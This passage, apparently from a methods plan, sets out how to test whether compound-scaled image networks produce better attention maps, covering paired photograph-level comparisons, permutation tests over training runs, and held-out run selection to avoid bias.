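The three comparisons would test compound scaling against scaling only depth, only width and only resolution. Having ten people rate one photograph is no substitute for using ten photographs, because all ten people see the same two maps. The raters should also see maps from different training runs, since their choices may otherwise reflect one run that happened to turn out well.

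The researchers would test all 25 networks on the same photographs, so that easy and difficult pictures affect each network equally. Pairing the scores by photograph can make comparisons much more precise. Suppose overlap scores have a standard deviation of 0.30 across photographs, but the difference between two networks on the same photograph has a standard deviation of 0.15. With 600 photographs per network, the standard error of the average difference is 0.006 if the scores are paired and 0.017 if they come from two separate sets of photographs. Hundal and colleagues used a paired test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, to compare training methods over ten splits of their data.

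More photographs can't make up for too few training runs, because the claim is about a scaling method, not one trained copy. A simple test is to average each run's scores over all the photographs and compare five compound runs with five runs of another method. There are 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five. If every compound run beats every run of the other method, only two of those divisions are as extreme, counting both directions, so the p-value is 0.008. With three runs of each, there are only 20 divisions, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.1. Cedro and Chlebus used three seeds per network, which is too few for this test to give a significant result.

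Finally, researchers would test whether covering more of the objects helps to explain the compound networks' gain in accuracy. They would compare the maps on two groups of photographs: those that all the methods usually classify correctly, and those that usually only the compound networks classify correctly. If coverage helps to explain the gain, the compound networks' lead in coverage should be larger in the second group. The researchers should choose the groups using three runs of each method and measure the maps on the other two. Otherwise they would select photographs on which particular compound runs happened to do well, and those runs' maps might look better for the same reason.
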